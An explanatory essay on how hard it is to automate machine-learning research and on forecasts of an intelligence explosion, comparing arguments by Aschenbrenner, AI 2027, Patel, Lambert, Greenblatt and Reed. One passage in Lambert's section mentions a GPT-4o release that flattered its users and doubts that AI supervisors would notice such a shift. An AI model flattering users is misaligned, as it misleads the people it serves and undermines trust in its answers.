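# How Hard It Is to Automate Machine-Learning Research, and How Sanity Checks Test an Intelligence Explosion

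## What the question is and what a sanity check can show

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI development so much that years of progress happen in months or less. AI progress comes mainly from more computing power ("compute"), which companies get by buying more or better chips, and from better software, which here includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. A *software intelligence explosion* is an acceleration that comes from AI-made improvements in software, with no added hardware. For example, an AI system might find a training method that needs half the compute. Its developer would use the freed compute to build a better model, which would find the next such method sooner on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on this route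 because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Writers on the subject often confuse how hard it is to build AI that can do machine-learning research with what happens to the pace of progress once such AI exists. Forecasters call the first question "timelines" and the second "takeoff". Early arrival need not mean fast takeoff. AI that does research as well as people could arrive in 2028 and give a single jump in speed that then levels off, or it could take until 2045 and set off runaway progress. The two questions also depend on different evidence. A test of how well AI systems run experiments helps show how hard such AI is to build, but it shows hardly anything about how fast good ideas run out, which affects takeoff.

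METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, traces much of the confusion to loose use of the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Some authors apply it to any feedback from AI to its own development. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for development with no humans involved. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected six decades of such terms and found that most were used only by the author who coined them.

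### From an idea to a finished model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model learns more if it is trained on easy texts before hard ones. To test this idea, she designs an experiment, choosing which small models to train, what data to use, and what to compare the results against. Someone writes the code, and the experiment runs on a cluster of chips for hours or days. Interpreting the results takes judgment, because a 1% gain might be real, or it might come from noise or a bug that let test questions leak into the training data. If the result holds up, the company tries the method on larger trial models and finally in a full training run, which can take three months or more.

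Running the experiment uses *experiment compute*, the computing power that goes into testing research ideas rather than training a final model or serving users. For example, training a hundred small models to compare different orderings of the data uses experiment compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

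An *automated coder* is AI that can do all of a leading AI company's programming and the technical work of running and scaling up experiments, but not necessarily choose or interpret the research. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, sets the threshold at replacing a company's entire coding staff. AI 2027's earlier *Timelines Forecast* defined the coder's job in much the same way, including the implementation of experiments but not the choice among ideas. With an automated coder, the researcher could describe her experiment in a paragraph and get working code back, but she would still have to think of the experiment and decide whether to believe the 1%.

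She supplies *research taste* there, which is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth doing and at reading their results. If two researchers have the same coding help and enough chips for ten experiments each, and one gets four useful findings while the other gets one, the difference is taste, provided luck doesn't explain it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's account of its own automation as of June 2026, places the current limit of automation at about this point. It reports that the company's Claude models match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but fall well short of them in choosing goals.

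*Research-level AI* can do all the work of a leading AI company's researchers at least as well as they do, from the first idea to the finished model. The company could ask it for a successor that is better at chemistry and leave the rest to it. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calls such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", in its 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The AI Futures Project uses the term "superhuman AI researcher". These terms do not all require the same level of ability. A later Forethought definition, which Cunningham quotes, requires AI that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The same person should forecast a later date for that than for AI that only matches human researchers.

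Forecasters use two measures of AI progress. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take an expert 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms, relative to a base year. If a company has ten times the computing power it had in 2024, and its algorithms now need a third of the compute to reach the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

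### Why four times the labour is not four times the progress

*Labour uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies a staff's effective research labour. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models by the AI safety group Redwood Research, illustrates this with a hypothetical choice. A company can either keep its AI tools or give them up and have every employee do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. If the company would value both options equally, the uplift is 4.

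People easily overestimate this number when they ask how long today's work would have taken by hand. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they choose now that they have it, and uplift in value. An engineer who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of twenty works twenty times faster on that task, but the gain in value is small if the dashboard was never worth twenty hours of work.

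Even a true uplift in labour does not produce an equal uplift in software progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, explains that AI research needs experiment compute as well as thinking, and a better coding tool adds no chips. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives butter and margarine as an example of goods that substitute freely, and left and right shoes as an example of goods that don't. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, so a company that hired ten times as many researchers but bought no chips would have most of them waiting for compute.

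Redwood Research assumes an elasticity close to 1, which means there is no hard ceiling, and multiplies labour to the power 0.55 by experiment compute to the power 0.45. Quadrupling labour on unchanged chips then multiplies the rate of software progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Under the same guesses, software accounts for two thirds of overall AI progress, and bigger training runs, which the extra labour doesn't affect, account for the remaining third. Overall progress therefore runs at ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times its old rate.

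So a labour uplift of 4, a software speed-up of 2.15 and an overall speed-up of 1.75 can all describe the same company at the same time. The powers are uncertain. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and with those the same fourfold uplift gives an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 2.1. An uplift in engineering alone has a smaller overall effect, because engineering is only part of research labour. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

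The overall figure is a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period or than they would have without AI help. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that from April 2024 the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster than before, a multiplier of 1.9 against the earlier period. But the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and with heavier use of training by trial and reward. The multiplier therefore doesn't show how much AI contributed to its own improvement.

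### The feedback loop

The idea of a loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than itself, and there would "unquestionably" follow an intelligence explosion. In its software form the loop has four steps:

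1. A company runs many copies of research-level AI, and its research labour grows far beyond its human staff.
2. That labour, with the company's experiment compute, finds better algorithms, data and training methods.
3. The company uses these to build a model that is more capable, or cheaper to run, on the same chips.
4. The new model takes over the research, which gives the company more labour or better labour, and the cycle starts again.

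"Unquestionably" is too strong. Each round adds research labour but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some step is held up by a shortage of people, compute or data.

The *returns parameter*, r, quantifies part of this contest. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple to double efficiency. If AI does all the research, more efficient software means proportionally more AI labour, and nothing else gets in the way, then progress accelerates while r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.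 Even an intelligence explosion would therefore stop accelerating at some point, and the dispute is over how far AI would advance before then.

### What a rough calculation can settle

A *sanity check* is a rough calculation or consistency test that shows whether a scenario's assumptions fit each other and known facts. Kwa gives an example where they don't. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that code is useless without a matching amount of thinking, reading and discussion. An AI that wrote all the code instantly would free half the day, so researchers could do twice as much of the other work, and useful code could at most double. The eightfold increase therefore rules out this scenario, unless at least three quarters of today's code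 is padding or work that nobody needed. This check only compares coding with the rest of a researcher's job, and doesn't show whether labour can substitute for experiment compute.

A check can also reveal an assumption that a scenario depends on but its supporters have not mentioned. Some growth equations imply that AI capabilities would rise to infinity by a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) showed that this cannot happen if every trip round the loop takes a fixed time, no matter how large the improvement on each trip. The time per trip has to shrink towards zero, so anyone who predicts such growth must assume that training runs, which currently last months, will shrink towards zero too. Ord's argument does not rule out slower explosions, including some in which growth is still faster than exponential.

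Passing a check proves much less than failing one, because incompatible scenarios can fit the same facts. Even Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare urgently for an explosion, say only that the route to one is "consistent with the existing evidence". Fast progress is especially ambiguous evidence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, presents a model in which the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification if research was productive to begin with. A failed check can also go out of date. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but they don't rule one out in the near future because the loop appears to be strengthening.

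Five checks matter most in this debate. One estimates the training compute needed for research-level AI, which helps show how hard it is to reach. The other four concern what would follow: how many copies a company's chips could run, the returns to research, whether compute would be a bottleneck for experiments however many researchers there were, and how well the speed-ups that companies report match the progress that outsiders can measure.

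Opinion divides roughly three ways. Some expect the step from automating coding to automating research to be short, and the feedback loop that follows to produce years of progress in months. Others think research is much harder to automate than coding, so that research-level AI would remain a long way off even after AI could program superbly. A third group expects research-level AI to arrive but the speed-up to fade as discoveries get harder and experiments wait for chips. In simulations by the AI Futures Project, some runs reach superintelligence within months of full automation, while in others progress fizzles out and only more compute can revive it. The fastest runs usually depend on the AI's research taste improving quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

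## The view that the step is short and the feedback fast

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any person, might then follow in less than a year. His argument requires AI to learn only one job, AI research, and to speed up a kind of progress that people already make.

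### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner argued that AI research happens entirely on computers, so a company can automate it without solving robotics or laboratory biology. Sceptics often point to those fields when they object that AI is far from doing everything people do. Aschenbrenner called automating AI research "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things", and some of the field's biggest breakthroughs do look simple. His examples include the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes f(x)+x instead of f(x), and normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable.

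He estimated that better algorithms had been raising the efficiency of AI about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Ten years at that rate would multiply efficiency by 100,000. Automated researchers would "need only to accelerate the existing trendlines" tenfold to fit ten years of progress into one. He compared the result to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. The new jump would start from AI that already matched expert researchers.

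Aschenbrenner expected a million times more research effort to speed up progress only tenfold. In place of a few hundred researchers, a company might run the equivalent of 100 million, and soon run them at much more than human speed. Redwood Research's formula estimates the speed-up by raising the increase in labour to a power. An exponent of about 0.17 would be enough for a tenfold speed-up, since a million to the power of one sixth is 10. Redwood Research's low guess for the exponent is 0.3, which leaves Aschenbrenner plenty of room for error unless a shortage of experiment compute sets a hard limit on the speed-up. The formula doesn't include such a limit.

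Aschenbrenner agreed that experiment compute was the most important obstacle, but he gave several reasons why automated researchers could get ten times as much from it. They could test ideas at small scale, as the inventors of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) did in 2017, using eight chips for a few days. They could also check every experiment for mistakes before running it. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding careless bugs and low-value experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Automated researchers might also have better intuition about how experiments will turn out. An intern told him that when he repeatedly proposed experiments to a senior researcher, the researcher kept saying he could already predict the result.

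He took two other obstacles less seriously. The last tenth of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate, but he guessed that this would add only a couple of years' delay, which put the tenfold acceleration in 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He also accepted that ideas get harder to find, but thought it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty grew just enough to cancel a millionfold increase in effort.

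The objection Aschenbrenner found most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading companies' models, which is surprising if more research effort speeds progress so much. One possible explanation is that most academics are less skilled than the companies' best researchers. That would not weaken Aschenbrenner's argument, because he imagined 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a star OpenAI researcher. But if the reason is that academics have few chips, his argument is weaker, because the copies would have to share chips too.

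### Human-only years and the multiplier

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turned this kind of argument into a dated sequence of milestones. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. A supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), *Takeoff Forecast*, gives the calculations behind the scenario's second half.

The first two milestones are an automated coder and then research-level AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland define both more strictly than usual. For each, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI workers as it has human researchers, with each worker finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best person. The next milestone is a "superintelligent AI researcher". Its lead over the company's best human, measured in doublings of the value of its work, is twice the best human's lead over the median one.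 The last milestone, superintelligence, has a similar lead in every kind of intellectual work.

For each step, the forecast first estimates how many years the research would take if people did it all without the AI they had just built, on a fixed stock of chips. It then divides these "human-only years" by the progress multiplier, which in this model compares software progress with and without AI. This usefully separates the size of the remaining problem from how fast AI gets through it. The table shows the median estimates, with 80% ranges in brackets. The estimates assume that the automated coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing.

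| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 5 | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Research-level AI | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

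The step from coder to researcher shows how the method works. Kokotajlo and Lifland split it into four cases:

- The first automated coder might turn out to be a full researcher already, or very close to one. They give this a 15% chance, since people are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard, and it would take no time at all.
- AI might lack some research skills but be able to learn them in new training exercises that need no more compute than the coder's did (25%). Building these would take people about two years.
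- The exercises might need much more compute, for example because they involve teams of AI workers on long projects (30%). People would then need about five years to make training efficient enough.
- The gap might be a scientific problem (30%). Perhaps research requires learning from far fewer examples than coding does, or perhaps nobody can score a piece of research well enough to train on the score. They again guess about five years.

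In one of the five-year cases, the step would last a year if progress ran at five times the human-only pace throughout, or about ten weeks at 25 times. The multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 during the step, because AI that is halfway to being a researcher already helps with more than code, so the step would take five or six months. Their simulation, which includes the easier cases, gives a median of 0.3 years, and the step takes less than a year in nine runs out of ten. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a longer combined estimate of 0.55 years.

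A critic would have to dispute either the distance from the coder to research-level AI or the multipliers. If research-level AI lies fifty human-only years beyond the coder, the gap is four or five years, even with the same multipliers. If the distance is five human-only years but the multiplier climbs only from 1.5 to 3, the gap is more than two years.

The multipliers in the table rest on thin evidence. For the automated coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland ask what else would change if coding became about 100 times as fast. A company could put all its chips behind its most important project, because they would no longer sit idle while someone wrote code for it. They guess that this alone contributes a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments, fewer bugs and more informative tests contribute smaller factors, and they reduce the total slightly because identical AI workers share the same blind spots.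 The product is 5.8, which they lower to 5 and call "just a guess".

The same kind of itemised calculation for research-level AI gives 417. They reject this as too high, which is a little awkward because they keep the same method's answer for the coder. They rely instead on two estimates from informal surveys, 26 and 24. One starts from researchers' guesses about how much they would slow down with a tenth of their compute. The other starts from guesses by five current or former employees of AI companies about how much faster progress would be with 30 fast copies of each colleague. The agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it appears, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, which comes from a survey of eight friends.

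Guesses matter even more in the later steps. To get 19 human-only years for the step after research-level AI, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes ten years of research to reach AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best one. Total research has then grown by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as wide, so the total must grow by half twice more, to about 34 years, which takes 19 more. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years for the next step. This sensitivity helps explain why the 80% range for superintelligence extends past 2100. The median path is an intelligence explosion, but progress stalls in a fair number of runs.

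In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that nearly all of the team considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, though it was not the whole team's best overall estimate. It was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but his median had moved later by publication. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the team's timelines had shortened dramatically again.

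### From checkable mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, found this route to superintelligence hard to believe until recently. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would work out how to build AGI (AI as generally capable as a person). The plan to run a million copies of such a researcher reminded him of the joke about the business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

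By November, Patel (2026) had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, and possibly in a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

He now thinks AI can do AI research without learning the way a child does, but he did not conclude that it had acquired the missing abilities. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he grants that models remain worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't edit his videos.

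Some of his evidence comes from inside AI companies. He cites a study of Anthropic in which METR attributed most of a recent acceleration there to AI. He also cites OpenAI's report that the researchers there who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. The OpenAI figures measure how much these researchers use AI, and a sevenfold increase in use could produce only a small gain in speed.

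Mathematics had more influence on Patel. As he tells it, models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve open problems. The first were minor ones that perhaps nobody had tried very hard to solve, but within months models solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He attributes this to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

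Patel accepts the objection that proving things is only part of mathematics, and quotes Toby Ord's remark that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions. But Patel argues that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, so it may matter less than people assume.

Patel then argues that it matters less still in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than the answers to a thousand conjectures. They care about conjectures mainly because the work might lead to a new theory. An AI company has the opposite priorities. If a change to the training recipe makes a model smarter, the company can use it tomorrow, even if nobody understands why it works. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. Trying a long list of possible tweaks might be a very good way to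 improve a language model, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

The comparison is weaker on the time and compute that testing takes. An AI system can test a proof by reasoning through it, or by running a proof checker that uses almost no compute, but to test a training recipe it has to train a model. The 88 hours that were enough for a Millennium Prize problem might cover only one or two decent-sized machine-learning experiments. Patel's analogy is a good reason to think AI can find and recognise better recipes, but a weaker reason to think it can do so as fast as it proves theorems.

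Patel's main historical example is the transformer, published in 2017. He reports an argument by Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Its central mechanism is attention, which lets a network draw directly on any earlier word in a text. Many researchers had already seen that attention could carry information across long passages and let more of the training run in parallel. If the parts already existed, a tireless system that had read every paper might have combined them sooner. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, a proposal for a tutorial, has a similar idea. The tutorial would rebuild the design step by step, starting from very simple models that predict a word from the few before it.

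Two years may be too high an estimate, because the transformer also uses residual connections, which date from late 2015, and layer normalisation, from 2016. A larger problem is that anyone who reconstructs the transformer today knows in hindsight which parts to combine. A researcher in 2015 had hundreds of published tricks to choose from, and most combinations would not have worked. Choosing the right few takes research taste, which AI is supposed to lack.

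A decent answer is that AI may not need much taste if it has enough compute to try everything. Aschenbrenner noted that the original transformer needed only eight chips for a few days. A company with 100,000 comparable chips could run 12,500 trials of that size at once. This works as long as small trials reliably show which ideas will still help in a full-sized model. Where they don't, somebody has to choose the few ideas that get a large, expensive test.

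Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects instead that a system can improve a score only after someone has defined it. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He also points out that improvements for one task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and it turned out to be good at generating images, and they first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

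Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of the improvement in data came from new ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other subjects, so research-level AI could do it too. But if data mattered more than design, then the transformer, the field's most famous invention, is not a typical example of how the field advances.

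Patel forecasts that the year after automation will bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years' worth. Redwood Research's guesses allow a quick check. If bigger training runs keep contributing at their usual rate, which is a third of today's progress, software progress has to be 8.5 times as fast to make the total six times as fast. If software progress scales with labour to the power 0.55, the central guess, that takes about 50 times the labour. At the pessimistic guess of 0.3, it takes more than 1,200 times. AI 2027's version of research-level AI, with 30 times the workers at 30 times the speed, supplies 900 times the labour, before accounting for its quality. So the forecast passes easily on the central guess and narrowly misses on the pessimistic one.

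### The premises and who denies them

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that beliefs of this kind combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. Many opponents accept the direction. Aschenbrenner, AI 2027 and Patel differ in their details, but their shared argument needs roughly five premises, each of which assumes the ones above it:

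1. AI will soon do nearly all of a leading company's programming and experimental engineering. Both rival views can accept this. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, fully agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years.
2. AI will then soon choose and interpret experiments as well as the best researchers do, because progress comes mostly from recipes that a measurement can check. People who think research is much harder to automate than coding deny this above all. Even AI 2027 gives a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, though it assumes that people could solve it in about five years.
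3. The improvements that AI finds will make models better in general, and not just on the researchers' measures. Lambert doubts this as well: he thinks that easier experimentation "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". His newsletter made a related point about AI 2027 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which saw no sign that language models were following AlphaGo, the Go program that trained its way far past human players.
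4. A huge increase in research labour will make software progress several times as fast, even if experiment compute hardly grows. People who expect the speed-up to fade deny this when they argue that experiments will be left waiting for chips.
5. The fast period will last long enough to carry AI past human experts in every field before the remaining discoveries get too hard. Those who expect a fading speed-up deny this too, among them the futurist Ramez Naam, whose sceptical essay is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

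The last premise requires less than it may seem to, because the loop does not have to sustain itself forever. Aschenbrenner argued that the one-time jump from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would probably outweigh diminishing returns for a good while, even if the explosion later died down. Patel's argument requires about one very fast year. An opponent therefore has to show that the burst would be small or very short, not just that it would end.

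The premises build on one another, so their probabilities multiply, and modest doubts about each produce a larger doubt about the conclusion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who expects full automation only around 2040, gave it about 20%. Someone who is 87% sure of each of the five premises, given those before it, would give all five about a 50% chance, close to Kokotajlo's figure. Someone who is 72% sure of each would end up near Erdil's 20%.

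## The view that research is much harder to automate than coding

Some people expect an automated coder within a few years but still think research-level AI is a long way off. Nathan Lambert has made the most detailed case for this view. He works on post-training, the later stages of training that turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Lambert often hears top researchers say that AI will be better than them at their jobs in a few years. He thinks they have watched models improve enormously at engineering and assume the same will happen with the rest of the job.

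### How companies improve their models

In April 2025 Lambert responded to AI 2027 in his newsletter, Interconnects. Leading models often score below 5% on a new benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, and have nearly solved it 18 months later. Lambert attributes these gains mostly to companies treating popular benchmarks as training goals, rather than to a steep rise in general intelligence. Companies can't train on the test questions, but they pay thousands or even millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical. If he is right, a model can become superb at coding without becoming any better at research.

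Lambert said that much of the research is work on data, in which researchers read through examples, build up intuitions and sometimes launch a "yolo run", a big training run based on a hunch. In Tülu 3, a post-training project he worked on, the team added a small artificial dataset to teach the model to follow instructions, and the model also got better at mathematics and reasoning. Lambert called this a lucky find, because no one could have reached it step by step by trying to improve a score. Mistakes are just as hard to foresee. OpenAI had recently released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Lambert doubted that AI supervisors would notice such a change in a model's manner.

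He agreed that AI would become very good at improving a narrow score by trial and error, such as *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. But he argued that this would not have led anyone to train GPT-3, or to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to get OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. AlphaGo succeeded by trial and error because it only had to play Go and the rules determined who had won, but AI research has no such rules.

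Lambert also doubted that companies would hand billions of dollars' worth of chips to automated researchers. Meta had used only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train its Llama 3 model, and companies needed more and more of their compute to serve customers.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out in a comment on the Interconnects essay that AI 2027 also treats research as much harder than coding, which is why it allows about five years for the step between them if only humans did the research. Research-level AI would by definition be better than people at the messy data work and at finding new approaches, so the dispute is about how long it would take to build.

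Greenblatt guessed that people working without AI help, on a fixed stock of chips, would need three to ten years to close the gap from coder to researcher, rather than thirty. The field had gone from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to GPT-4 in about ten years, and this gap seemed much smaller to him. He conceded that growing compute drove much of that progress. If half of it came from added compute, the same progress on fixed chips would have taken about twenty years, and closing a gap a quarter as wide would take five. The estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the gap, which Greenblatt judged only by intuition.

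Greenblatt had a better answer on money. The cost of running a model of a given quality was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, depending on the task. If automated researchers made it fall much faster, they would save more compute than they used. He accepted that companies' reluctance to put all their chips into research was some evidence of limited returns. He also thought AI 2027 was too optimistic about the automated coder, which he expected to speed up progress by a factor of about three, rather than five.

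Lambert answered that the five-year figure was not well grounded. Greenblatt agreed, but said he knew of no better way to make the estimate. Lambert also said that the gains models were making did not necessarily give them scientific reasoning or intuition. Greenblatt called this a possible "big crux", because AI that made no progress on large parts of the problem would get stuck there, however fast everything else went.

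Lambert has since softened his position. His 2025 essay cited the common question of why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had made no discoveries, but models have now solved famous open problems in mathematics. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, treats mathematics as an exception. He expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but does not expect the same of coming up with hypotheses or building intuition. In October he went further and found it reasonable to predict that AI would automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least for choosing network designs and data for the current kind of model. This is a large concession because he had expected AI to struggle most with data.

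He still has two main reasons for doubt. One is that a good researcher has to improve a model in many ways at once. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he estimated that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills. The other is that better trial and error may never produce a new approach on the scale of reasoning models. He remembers the excitement during his PhD about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

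Other researchers' forecasts about the same bottleneck differ by years. For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed three of them, and Lambert had an AI model summarise their forecasts. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, thought AI would take five to ten years to make researchers ten times as productive, because people would still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said about two years, though he also said that models are held back by poor judgment and an inability to check their own work well enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident still. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

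### *The Goodhart Singularity*

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. He argues that AI improving itself inside a datacentre would get better and better test scores without getting much better at anything outside it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

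Reed's first premise is that AI gets good at what it practises. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while losing at noughts and crosses, which would be strange if both tasks drew on one general ability. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week building each exercise to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone would work this way if training on one skill reliably improved the others.

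The second premise is that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. For most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. For example, models can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion and still play it badly.

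Someone might reply that automated researchers could invent methods that learn from far less data. Reed answers that even a method a thousand times as efficient would learn nothing if the relevant data did not exist. He also thinks that most past gains in efficiency came from better data rather than better algorithms.

Reed also doesn't think AI could generate the missing data by simulation, because automated researchers would have to grade work they did not yet understand. Even in coding, where grading is comparatively easy, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects. An AI trying to make its successor better at winning elections could judge its progress only by a test of winning elections. Reed adds a more speculative reason, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether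 a product is good depends on the preferences of millions of people, who reveal them only by choosing, so there is nothing to simulate until somebody offers them the product.

Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most skills by doing real work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive. He applies the same reasoning to *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job. An AI with this ability could start work knowing little and catch up quickly. But its designers would need to test continual-learning methods on a varied set of real problems to find out which method is better.

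One reader of the essay objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that generalisation need not improve smoothly with data. Networks sometimes "grok" a task, meaning that they suddenly begin to solve new examples after a long period of memorising old ones. The reader also mentioned a start-up that trains models specifically to generalise, and suggested that artificial data, or cheap data from industries where AI is easy to deploy, might be enough.

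The point about easy industries is the strongest objection. Grokking still requires examples to learn from, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing data. But companies sell their models while they do research, so no leading company resembles Reed's sealed datacentre. Real-world data will keep arriving, though perhaps not fast enough. Beren Millidge, another of Patel's guests, thought that if superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2036, the most likely technical reason would be a lasting gap between training and reality. He still thought such a gap unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice.

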